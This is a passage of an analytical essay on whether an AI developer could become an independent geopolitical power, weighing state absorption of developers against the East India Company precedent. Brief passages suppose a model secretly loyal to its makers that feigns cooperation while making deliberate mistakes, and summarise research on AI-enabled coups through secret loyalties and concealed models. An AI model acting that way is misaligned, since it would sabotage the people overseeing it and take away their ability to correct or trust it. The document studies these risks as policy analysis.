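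This answer works against slow measures such as export controls. It does little against cutting the power, which takes minutes and works even on superhuman AI. The developer would be safe only if the government didn't know it had to act, or had come to depend on the AI so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. Cotra expects that kind of dependence, which resembles Ukraine's dependence on Starlink. It would give the developer infrastructural power over its home state, a power that even SpaceX has only to a limited degree.

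### Copying and close rivals

Kokotajlo began his 2019 essay with the view he wanted to refute, that no single project gains a decisive advantage because others are always only slightly behind and coalitions form to offset the leader. This view applies balance-of-power theory to AI developers. It describes the situation well as long as the leading companies stay within a few months of one another and progress does not speed up greatly. Under those conditions, a government that distrusted one developer could buy from another.

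Rivals also learn from the leader's products. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other developers training their own models on Claude's answers. That share would be roughly $2 billion in nine months. Some of it may not have been for copying, but it suggests that a company can't sell access to a model without also helping its competitors.

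Open-weight models limit the leader in another way. Anyone can download and run them, so a government can use one without any company's permission. They trail the best closed models, but defenders don't always need the best. If a somewhat older model can find and fix most of the flaws the newest one would exploit, the leader's advantage is tolerable. Cotra's conclusion requires a gap so wide that every other AI is "woefully inadequate" for defence.

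A company could try to widen the gap by keeping its best model to itself, as in Cotra's second route. This would be expensive, though perhaps less so than it looks. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months on its purchases and leases, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its cash would cover that almost twice over, so it could stop selling for a year. Investors would object, but the founders have enough votes to overrule them. Customers and governments would immediately notice that sales had stopped, so a company that wanted secrecy would do better to keep selling an older model.

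Kokotajlo thought that theft would matter less than it did in the Industrial Revolution. Spies then had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas at the pace of AI progress he assumed, they would have only a few years, or even months, to penetrate a single company. He was probably right that spies would have less time, but he may have overestimated how hard the theft would be. A British factory depended on machines and skilled workers that were hard to move, but a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who stole them would have the whole model. That would nearly close a 48-month gap in a day. Running the model would still take a great deal of computing power, so the main beneficiaries would be large companies and states.

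### From software to force

A pole has to perform well in war, but an AI developer depends on data centres, which are easy to find and hard to move. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers what China might do if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China did. One possibility is "kinetic strikes on US data centers", meaning bombing or missile attacks. The American military would deter or respond to such an attack, which no developer could do itself. A company close to superintelligence would need more protection from its home state than an ordinary company does, because its success would make it a target.

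One can reply that the company would protect itself once its AI had designed better weapons. Much depends on how long that would take. On the fastest view, AI far beyond human ability would need only months or even weeks to produce technology that people would have taken centuries to develop. Others who also expect rapid change think that companies would first have to automate mines, factories and laboratories, which would take years and be visible to everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the related question of how soon AI could keep itself going if all humans died. Cotra thinks AI is close to having this ability, while Lee thinks it might never have it. They disagree about robots and about tacit knowledge, the skill that workers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

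Their disagreement matters here because weapons come from the same physical economy. A company whose AI had designed a perfect missile would still need explosives, machine tools, a test range and people who knew how to use them. It could hire contractors, but weapons contractors need licences and mostly work for governments. A cyberattack needs none of this, which makes it the most plausible form of force for a company. A cyberattack could do great damage to a power grid or a bank, but it could not stop soldiers from entering the company's offices.

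One commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, overwhelming in a single important capability. The commenter added that a lead in software becomes a strategic threat only once it is converted into something other than software. Waltz's rule about combined capabilities also requires capabilities beyond software, so a frontier developer might get a tall advantage in months but would need a broad one to become a pole.

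The conversion would be hard to keep secret, because building weapons would involve suppliers, contractors and many of the company's own staff, any of whom could warn the government. Having outside evaluators inside the company would make secrecy harder still, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to honour its promise to allow this. AI workers could reduce the number of people who needed to know, as long as the AI was loyal to the company.

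The conversion could still succeed if takeoff was very fast, if officials misunderstood what they saw, or if the company persuaded them that its work was for their benefit. The last is the most realistic, since a government might welcome the new weapons and pay for them. But the company would then be arming its home state. To become a separate pole, it would have to keep command of the weapons after the government knew what they could do.

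## The case that the home state takes over the company's power

Many writers on AI policy expect the home state to take command of a developer's technology long before the developer has any weapons. This process, called absorption, does not require the state to own the company. If these writers are right, a developer's success would strengthen the United States or China, and the number of poles would stay the same.

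### How absorption would work

The process begins when a company develops technology that matters to national security and officials learn of it, perhaps from the company, a customer or a spy. They worry that an enemy will get the technology and that their own armed forces will not, so they ask for information. What they learn usually worries them more, and if the company refuses a request, they have a reason to turn it into an order.

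The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) divides the process into stages. The last column of the table is inferred from that account.

| Stage | What the government gains | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports, knowledge of large computing clusters | What to build, sell and release |
| Conditional permission | A say over risky releases, over who may use them and over where the model files may go | What to build, and most sales |
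| Operational integration | Classified versions, secure facilities, a hand in allocating computing capacity | Commercial products and much of the research |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership | Nothing the government doesn't delegate |

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards the later stages. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology or research. Officials might learn about a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on the models, or China might achieve a breakthrough.

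By mid-2026 the United States had reached the first stage and parts of the next two. An executive order that June gave the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary for developers, and the order rejected licensing. Officials had also temporarily restricted access to one Anthropic model, and Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

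The stages do not have to happen in order. In 2023 President Biden required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Washington had less information about these models and clusters for more than a year. The Cairo Review argues that the 2023 order still established the principle that such models are not purely private assets. Perhaps it did, but officials can't use that principle to find out what is running in a data centre.

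In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think the government had to own the developers. Its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. By October 2026 the developers had not merged and Congress had not spent such sums, though his deadline had not passed.

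Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) imagine a more literal takeover in *AI and Geopolitics*. In one of the four scenarios they put to experts, the American government nationalises AI development on the model of the Manhattan Project.

The main alternative to these forecasts is soft nationalization, in which a government controls a private company through law, contracts, access rights and licences instead of owning it. People who expect this outcome argue that ownership would be costly and unnecessary. Some frontier developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars that have built their long-term plans around AI, and a government would have trouble separating the developer from the rest of the business. The government wants control over cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China, and it can have that without running the company's commercial products.

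Critics of this forecast reply that it treats AI as an ordinary technology, and that a government that believed superintelligence was close would find the money and change the law. They are probably right that fear matters more than cost, but the disagreement matters little for polarity, because the state ends up in command either way.

China already has most of the powers that soft nationalization would give Washington. Beijing can direct private companies through party channels, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it makes formal seizure less necessary. Seizure also carries a risk for Beijing, because a nationalized developer might lose its best researchers and fall behind. Beijing would consider harsher measures if, for example, a company became indispensable and resisted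 guidance.

### What American law can compel

Soft nationalization depends on legal powers. The four that matter most in the United States compel very different things.

Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War (Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026). It lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders. It also lets the government demand information from industry, which is how Biden justified his reporting rules.

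The Defense Production Act was designed for steel and ships, and it works best on things a company already makes. The government could most easily use it to give the military priority access to an existing model. It is much less clear whether the government could make a developer drop its conditions on how customers use the model, or retrain the model to do things it refuses to do. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded. Some experts told AP that using the law this way would be unprecedented.

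Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before chips, software or technical knowledge leave the country. It can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular product. Letting an employee on a temporary visa see controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the controls can affect a developer's staff as well as its customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Export controls can stop a company from sharing its technology but cannot make it produce anything or hand anything over.

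The government can refuse to buy from a company and bar contractors from using its products in government work. The Pentagon does this by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The company keeps its technology but loses revenue, and other suppliers see what happens to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. This threat is strongest against a company the government can do without. Lawfare reported that when the Pentagon announced such a designation for Anthropic, it allowed six months for the transition. The delay suggests that the military could not easily stop using Claude at once.

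Officials can classify information, making it a crime to share it with anyone who lacks clearance. But under the executive order that governs classification, they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of a developer's own research. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because American law treats information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used this rule to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Congress has not extended the rule to AI. However, a developer that takes on classified contracts has to keep that work secret and let the government decide which employees may do it.

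A government can use these powers effectively to get information, stop sales and obtain existing products, but they work poorly for making a company invent something. A determined government could ask Congress to rewrite the rules, as Waltz would expect. A company might also defeat an order in court, but it would then be relying on one branch of the state for protection against another. Its win would show that the president's authority has limits, but would not make the company independent of the state.

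### Using the networks that companies build

A state can also gain power from companies without interfering in their everyday business, as Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence*. Businesses tend to join the network that other businesses already use, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Each hub has offices and equipment in some state's territory. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

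Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks created it in the 1970s because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telex, but governments later used it for other purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union law.

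Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies had both for payments, so together they could monitor transactions (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from the payment system (the chokepoint effect). On the internet, the US government had only the panopticon effect, because it could make American companies hand over data but had no institutions for ordering them to exclude whole countries.

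The view that the home state takes over a company's power explains Starlink in Ukraine better than the view that SpaceX was a separate power. On this reading, much of Musk's power in 2022 came from a gap in American institutions, the lack of a Pentagon contract, which the government could fill once it noticed.

The state that gains from a hub does not have to be its home state. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and in 2018 the EU opposed Trump's decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway, after American officials had warned that it could face penalties. A company in a small country may therefore come under the control of a stronger state rather than its own government.

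Suppose that thirty governments used one American developer's AI to run their tax systems and find flaws in their software. The developer would be a hub, and the US government might order it to hand over records of what those governments had asked the AI, or to cut one of them off. The governments would then depend on the United States through the company, and would have good reason to count the company's power as American.

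Farrell and Newman updated their argument in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), writing that other powers now have chokepoints too. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) gives the example of rare earths, metals that many industries need. China dominates the supply, and the United States eased some of its threats to keep it flowing. This weakens the claim that Washington can use its companies' networks as it likes. But states hold the new chokepoints, so they don't support the claim that corporations can be poles.

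### Whether a government can seize know-how

The best objection to absorption is that a government might destroy a company's power by trying to take it. A former technical employee of a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, argues this in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Nobody has a reliable method for building the best model. Success depends on judgement and tacit knowledge, much of it held by a few people. Many of them are already rich, care about how their employer uses AI, and can leave for a rival at any time because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

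The essay follows an imaginary clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic to its end:

1. The government obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within three months, competitors have better ones.
2. It asks for the newest model and gets one that refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it.
3. It forces Anthropic to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important researchers leave.
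4. Investors begin to fear further interference, so Anthropic struggles to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy.
5. The government rescues Anthropic in return for board seats and more classified work. Clearance rules divide the staff and slow everything down.
6. The government now controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment with invented details. Meta's experience gives some support to the third step. It offered researchers pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the leaders by early 2026, so hiring talented people was evidently not enough to create an effective team. But Meta was trying to build such a team, whereas a government that took over a leading developer would start with one. The fourth step looks weaker than it did in early 2026 because Anthropic now has a large reserve of cash.

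Even if the whole story is right, it shows only that the government could ruin Anthropic without gaining much, not that the company is independent. Officials who foresee the damage may hold back, as Nye and Keohane expected governments to do, and this gives the company some bargaining power. But that power belongs mostly to the employees. If they left for another developer in San Francisco, Anthropic would lose its position, but the United States would only be delayed. The country would fall behind only if many of them went abroad or stopped working on AI.

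Jhallard also argues that the objection will weaken if developers succeed in automating their own research, as they are trying to do, because they will then depend less on people who can leave. A developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one that needs only 15 executives to oversee automated research resembles an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A government that waits might therefore gain control without destroying anything.

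This is a serious problem for Cotra's argument. The company she describes could become strong enough to be a pole only after AI had taken over most of its research. By then, much of its know-how would be in files and computers, which a government can seize far more easily than it can make unwilling scientists stay. The company would therefore lose the protection its staff gave it at about the time it needed it most.

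The company might still be protected from a takeover if its AI refused to work for anyone else. A researcher who dislikes the new management can resign, but a model trained to be loyal to its makers could do more damage, for example by pretending to cooperate while making deliberate mistakes. The government would have to detect the loyalty and train it out, perhaps without help from anyone who knew how the model acquired it. Nobody knows how hard this would be with an AI far more capable than today's.

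### Control without seizure

A government can avoid much of the damage in jhallard's story by controlling who may use a model instead of taking over the company that makes it. It can block a release with an enforceable order to the developer, or to the cloud company whose computers run the model, and the order doesn't depend on researchers' willingness to work hard. The Cairo Review concluded from the restriction on Anthropic's model in June 2026 that the dispute was more about who decides when a model is safe to release than about ownership.

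This is a good reply on independence, because a company that cannot lawfully sell its main product without permission is under someone's authority. It is weaker on whose strength the AI adds to. A state that can only forbid a company to use its technology can prevent the company from acting as a rival power, but this veto does not give the state the technology. To absorb the capability, the state also needs up-to-date models that its own soldiers and analysts can use.

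The home state can usually get a developer's cooperation by offering something in return. Developers need chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, and governments can help with all of them. Most developers also want government contracts. Lockheed Martin is privately owned and its engineers are free to resign, but people still count its aircraft as part of American power. Jhallard would answer that an AI developer run like Lockheed Martin would be too slow to stay in front. If Chinese developers are only months behind, that slowness would hurt the United States, but it would not make the developer a pole.

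A bigger gap in the argument is that control over releases does nothing about a model that a company never releases, and Cotra's second route to power is for a company to keep its best AI to itself. The 30-day arrangement of June 2026 is voluntary and covers models that a developer plans to release. Absorption starts with officials learning what a company has. Losing sight of a training run can provoke a government to take control, but only if the government notices. At the speed of progress Cotra fears, officials might learn too late.

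Companies have a strong reason to tell the government what they are building. Situational Awareness argues that a private company probably can't protect superintelligent AI from the full efforts of Chinese spies. It would need help from American intelligence agencies, which would want to vet the staff and monitor the work, and it might need the government to guard its data centres. The company would have to give up much of its secrecy to get this protection, but its technology would be easier to steal without it.

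If Washington can suddenly restrict an American model, foreign customers have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models that they can run themselves. If they switch, the United States would have more control over the company but less of the leverage that Farrell and Newman describe, because the company would have fewer foreign customers.

### When a company captures the state

Absorption could also fail because the company, or someone in charge of it, takes over the government. In Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this safeguard.

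The paper describes three dangers. A leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or develop weapons. A president would be best placed to do the first, while the head of an AI company would have better opportunities for the other two.

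Aschenbrenner had the same fear. In Situational Awareness, he called it "quite plausible" that chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the American government, so he wanted the government's chain of command to control superintelligence. A single government project would stop a rogue executive from acting alone. But it would also put the best AI in the hands of a few people, possibly including the president, which is one of the conditions the coup paper warns about.

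Capture is easiest at the stage of operational integration, when the state's agencies have come to rely on a company's models. The same facts can then fit either absorption or capture. Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA may be helping the government master the company's technology, or they may be making the agency dependent on the company. A former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board, where he might represent either side's interests to the other. The difference between absorption and capture is whose decision stands when the company and the elected government disagree.

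Even if a company captured its home state, the pole would still be a state. Suppose the head of an AI company took control of the American government. He would command its armed forces, collect its taxes and hold its territory. China and Russia would have to plan around the United States as they do today, probably with more fear. The number of units would not change, as with the partial merger of business and government that Bremmer described. When Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in 1799, the other great powers were still dealing with France, though under a new ruler with different aims.

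Someone who captured the US government might keep his company's name and govern through its offices, leaving Congress and the president in place but powerless. The organisation he ran would still have final control over force in a large territory, which Ruggie thought distinguished states from everything else. It would therefore be a state, though one with an unusual history and constitution.

The number of units could change if the attempt partly succeeded. The company's leaders might hold AI-run weapons and the area around their data centres while the elected government held the rest of the country. In that civil war, the company's side would become a separate unit if it could govern and defend what it held, and a pole only if it were also among the strongest units in the world. Until one side won, other states would face a divided and probably weaker United States.

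## Whether any company has been a unit in a balance of power

Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, several European trading companies governed territory and commanded armies. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes these company-states as hybrids, owned by merchants and investors who wanted profits but chartered to wage war, make treaties, collect taxes and punish criminals. The English East India Company became the most powerful of them and is the best candidate for a company that was once a pole.

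### The Company's charter, revenue and army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later charters added powers of government. From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. In the late 1660s Charles II gave it Bombay, which he had received from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry.

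*The Company-State* (Stern 2011) argues that the English East India Company was a government of sorts long before the 1750s, the decade in which historians used to say it stumbled into an empire as a trading firm. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, notes that by the late 1680s the Company was at war with both Siam and the nawab (governor) of Bengal, and had given Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen. In 1689 its directors told their officials in Bombay that revenue would "make us a nation in India". But the Company was not yet strong enough for that, and its war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, ended in 1690 with the Company paying a fine and asking for the emperor's pardon.

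The East India Company became a great power in India by gaining control of Bengal. Robert Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had twenty million subjects, an army of fifty thousand men and an income of £5–6 million a year, roughly half of what the British government raised. He may have overstated the number of subjects. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, puts the number of Bengalis the Company began to tax at ten million, which was still twice the population of England.

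By 1800, according to Srivastava, the Company's forces were larger than England's. A common estimate for 1803 is about 200,000 men, which would be twice the size of the British army. Most were Indian soldiers under British officers. The ratio is somewhat misleading because Britain had just cut its army during a short peace with France and soon enlarged it again. It also leaves out the Royal Navy. The Company had armed ships, but they could not have fought a European battle fleet.

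### A power among the Indian states

As Mughal rule weakened in the eighteenth century, the emperor's enemies and former provinces competed for his territory. The strongest were Mysore in the south, the Marathas in the west and centre, and between them Hyderabad, whose ruler was called the nizam. No authority could restrain them, so this was an anarchy in Waltz's sense.

The Company fought Mysore four times between 1767 and 1799 and the Marathas three times between 1775 and 1818. Around 1780 Mysore, the Marathas and Hyderabad agreed to fight it together, and Mysore's army destroyed a Company force near Madras. The Company broke up the coalition by returning a district to Hyderabad and making a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782.

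Ten years later, the Company, the Marathas and Hyderabad were fighting Mysore together, and in 1792 they took half its territory. In 1798 the nizam dismissed his French-officered troops and agreed to host and pay for Company battalions, which left him with little independence. Hyderabad then helped the Company defeat Mysore for good in 1799. These alliances make sense only if the Company is counted among the Indian powers.

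Other powers therefore balanced against the Company, and also wanted it as an ally against each other. In 1785 the Company's representative at the court of Mahadji Shinde, the leading Maratha ruler, reported that envoys from several Indian states had offered to join the English against Shinde. The representative had an interest in making the Company look popular, but the alliances of the following decade make his report plausible.

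The Company could also protect itself on land, and it became the strongest power in India. Its independence is harder to establish. It collected Bengal's taxes in the emperor's name, but he could not make it obey him. In 1784 its governor-general, Warren Hastings, dismissed the emperor's authority as "a splendid bubble". London had more authority over the Company, but a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for officials there to start and end a war.

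The Company's directors also resisted the British government on questions of war. In 1769 the Crown asked that the commander of a royal ship going to India have a vote in the Company's councils there. The directors refused to give the Crown a general say in war and peace, and allowed the commander to take part only when the king's forces were involved.

By the time the Company dominated India, however, it had lost much of this independence. British ministers chose a politician, Richard Wellesley, as governor-general. He defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas in 1803, and the directors complained about the cost of his wars. The Company was most plausibly a pole in its own right between 1765 and 1784, when it was one of several strong Indian powers and Parliament had only begun to control it. Even then it was a pole of a regional system, while Waltz usually counted the great powers of the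 whole system.

### Part of British power in Europe

The Company is a much weaker candidate on the same questions in Europe. Its charter did not let it make war on European powers without permission. Its directors and shareholders met in London, where Parliament and the courts could reach them immediately. It also needed the Royal Navy, and Peers notes that it lost some autonomy each time it asked the Admiralty for help.

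European governments fought and bargained over the Company's possessions as part of their own rivalries. France captured Madras in 1746, and Britain recovered it two years later by handing back Louisbourg, a fortress in what is now Canada. Similarly, France helped Mysore against the Company to weaken Britain.

The Company did conduct some diplomacy with other Europeans. During a war of 1749–54, it negotiated secretly with the French East India Company to divide territory and exchange prisoners. In 1763 it agreed with the Dutch company on who should be nawab of Bengal. These talks show that companies could deal with one another much as states do, but the talks concerned India, far from the places where the companies' home states might have objected.

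Clive's figures suggest that the Company's revenue and army would have been respectable even by European standards. It was not a unit in Europe's balance of power because it could not protect itself at sea and depended on Parliament, and more money would not have changed that dependence.

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, had a similar double position. In the seventeenth century it had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas, and it took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from Portugal. The company thus beat a European state in Asia, but Portugal was also an enemy of the Dutch Republic for much of that time.

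By the late eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company ruled more people in Asia than lived in the Netherlands, but governing them cost more than its trade brought in. It lost many ships when Britain and the Dutch Republic went to war in 1780. By 1800 it was bankrupt, and the Dutch state took over its debts and territory.

### Eighty-five years of absorption

Britain took over its company in steps, each of which followed a crisis or the expiry of the charter.

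| Step | Trigger | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Wars, corruption and lost tea sales left the Company needing a £1.5 million bailout | Parliament named Hastings governor-general, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and gave ministers access to letters about Indian government |
| India Act, 1784 | The Company had fought costly wars and refused to dismiss Hastings | Six commissioners gained final authority over the government of India; Parliament banned wars of conquest; the Company kept its trade and most appointments |
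| Charter Act, 1813 | The charter was expiring, and other British merchants wanted to trade with India | The Company lost its monopoly there, except in tea, but kept the China trade; Parliament declared the Crown sovereign over Company territory |
| Charter Act, 1833 | The charter was expiring again, and merchants wanted the China trade | The Company stopped trading and governed India for the Crown; its shareholders got a guaranteed dividend from Indian revenue |
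| Government of India Act, 1858 | Company soldiers began the Indian rebellion of 1857 | The Crown took over the territory, the army and the administration |

The process took 85 years from the first act, or 93 from the grant of the diwani. The Company remained a legal shell until 1874. As with soft nationalization today, the government had gained most of the control long before it took ownership.

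Parliament had first tried taking a yearly payment in place of any claim on Bengal's revenue. The directors agreed in 1767 to give it £400,000 a year, but within three years they could not afford it. In 1773 Parliament attached conditions to the bailout and resolved that the Company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors said they would rather do without the money, but Parliament passed the act anyway.

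This fits Waltz's claim that states rewrite the rules when it matters to them, but the British state acted slowly. In 1773 Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to settle who owned Bengal. The Company had friends in Parliament, and its monopoly was the main way of bringing Indian wealth to Britain. In 1782 Parliament called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was in the middle of a war, and he stayed until 1785.

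Scholars disagree about why Britain stopped tolerating a company that governed. Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 and found that the Company came to describe its authority as its own right rather than a privilege from the Crown and Parliament. She thinks this claim alarmed politicians in London. Phillips and Sharman put more weight on the Company's inability to pay for an empire and still make a profit, and on the fact that European states were learning to govern distant places themselves.

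The timing of the acts favours Phillips and Sharman, since the first followed a financial crisis and none followed a mere declaration of rights. But Srivastava's evidence helps explain why Parliament demanded control in 1773 even though the Company had previously borrowed from the government without oversight. The directors were defending their jobs and income, so their language may show what they thought would persuade as much as what they believed. In 1833 the British politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, whom Stern quotes, still found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should have such powers.

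### Why states displaced their rivals

Companies were one of several kinds of organisation that competed with states. In medieval Europe, kingdoms existed alongside city-states, such as Venice, and leagues of cities. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, defeated the king of Denmark in a war that ended in 1370. By about 1650, city-states and leagues had declined badly.

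In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt denies that the victory of sovereign states over city-states and leagues was inevitable, and he rejects the explanation that states won because they were bigger and better at war. He sets out his own explanation in a 1994 article, *Institutional Selection in International Relations*. He defines a sovereign state as one with fixed borders and one final authority inside them. City-states had borders but often no clear ruler, and leagues had neither.

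Sovereigns could stop their subjects from enjoying common benefits without paying for them, and could impose standard coins, weights and measures. Trade became cheaper, and the kingdom could afford more war. Military strength therefore came partly from better organisation.

Sovereigns also preferred to deal with each other because it was easier than dealing with leagues. If a king signed a treaty, his neighbours knew which territory it covered and could expect him to make his subjects obey. A league could not promise this, because its negotiator might not speak for all its towns, and a town that disliked the terms could ignore them. Towns and merchants noticed which arrangement worked and either joined a state or copied one.

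The East India companies avoided some of the leagues' problems and were more coherent organisations than the Hanseatic League. A board of directors could commit the whole company, and shareholders could not withdraw their own port from a treaty. But foreigners could not be sure whether a company or its home government had the last word. In July 1785 the English Company's council in Bengal felt it necessary to assure Shinde that the new India Act did not weaken its actual authority. A ruler who doubted that authority had reason to prefer a treaty with London.

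Competition outside Europe favoured companies for a long time. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, argue that company-states drove European expansion more than sovereign states did. They explain in their article that early modern governments had little money and could hardly supervise an official on the other side of the world, whereas a company could raise capital for decades rather than for one voyage, maintain its own warships and give its agents a share of the profits. Portugal ran its Asian trade through royal officials who often used their three-year terms to enrich themselves, and it lost ground to the Dutch and then the English.

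The advantage disappeared in the nineteenth century, when governments had salaried officials, better finances and navies that suppressed piracy. The Independent Institute's review of *Outsourcing Empire* also cites international law, which increasingly recognised only states and so left no room for the custom-made bargains companies had struck with local rulers. When European governments chartered new company-states in Africa and the Pacific late in the century, most quickly failed or lost money for years.

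Spruyt's argument therefore supports Waltz's rule only under certain conditions. States won where rivals were close together and needed reliable partners, and companies did well where distance made direct rule too difficult. Whether a new kind of unit can compete with states depends on what the competition rewards, as Ruggie's criticism of fixed units would suggest.

### Whether the Company had become a state

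A critic could say that an organisation with an army, courts and millions of subjects is a state, even if it is called a company. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of Hastings, called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant" in 1788. If he was right, the Company is no exception to the rule that only states can be poles.

Charles Tilly, a sociologist who studied how European states formed, gives this objection its best support. His most famous line, which Singh and Reuel quote, is that "war made the state and the state made war". In a 1985 essay, "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime", he compared early rulers to racketeers. Rulers fought rivals outside their territory, suppressed rivals inside it, protected those who paid, and took the money for all this from the population. They needed taxes to fight, and collecting taxes required officials and obedience, which made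 it easier to fight. Rulers therefore built up treasuries, courts and bureaucracies while trying only to win the next war.

The Company followed the same path in Bengal. War brought it revenue, which paid for more soldiers, whose wars required more revenue. By the mid-1770s Hastings had set up a revenue board and two courts. He argued that collecting revenue was a job for a state rather than a trading company. On Tilly's account, an organisation was a state because of what it did, so it hardly matters that the Company had shareholders.

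The objection is largely right about Bengal, but it turns the rule back into a definition, which can't tell us whether a company might grow into a state. An organisation that began as a trading firm became one of the leading powers in India while private investors still owned it, and its power would have mattered to the ruler of Mysore whether he called it a company or a state.

The Company also never became an ordinary state, which can survive financial trouble by raising taxes or refusing to pay its creditors. The Company had to keep shareholders content and persuade Parliament to renew its charter, so it could lose political powers in India after a bad year in the tea trade. The Dutch company's bankruptcy ended its rule altogether. Burke came close to describing this when he said that Parliament should regard the Company as "a subordinate sovereign power". It was supreme over its Indian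 subjects but subordinate to the country that had chartered it.

### Companies without territory

The English company's history offers little support for the idea that a company could be a pole without territory. Land taxes paid for most of the company's army, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Before it held Bengal, it was rich and well armed for a company, but the Mughals beat it easily.

The Dutch company of the seventeenth century is a better precedent, because its power rested more on ships and ports than on large provinces. It suggests that a company needs less land if it has strong forces of its own. Today's technology companies have neither the land nor the forces. As Atal and colleagues point out, colonial companies had their own armies, whereas technology billionaires who want to govern land rely on states to turn their property into territory. In 2021 the governor of Nevada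 proposed letting technology companies levy taxes and run courts if they bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down after a public outcry, and the companies had no way to proceed without him.

A company might be able to get dependable revenue and military power without territory. If many governments could not function without its AI, their payments might be as dependable as Bengal's land tax, and machines might replace some soldiers. The history of the East India companies can't settle whether this is possible, since nobody in the eighteenth century could sell anything comparable. But governments that depended on the AI would have strong reasons to seize it or stop paying, and the company would need some way to prevent this, as the English company did with its army.

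An AI developer would also need another way to gain the time that distance gave the East India Company, whose officials had months to act before London could stop them. Washington can reach a developer's headquarters in minutes, but the very fast AI progress that Cotra fears might give the developer a similar head start. Parliament overcame the delay in reaching Bengal because the East India Company's directors, shareholders and charter were all in England.

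## Who prevailed when Washington and AI developers clashed in 2026

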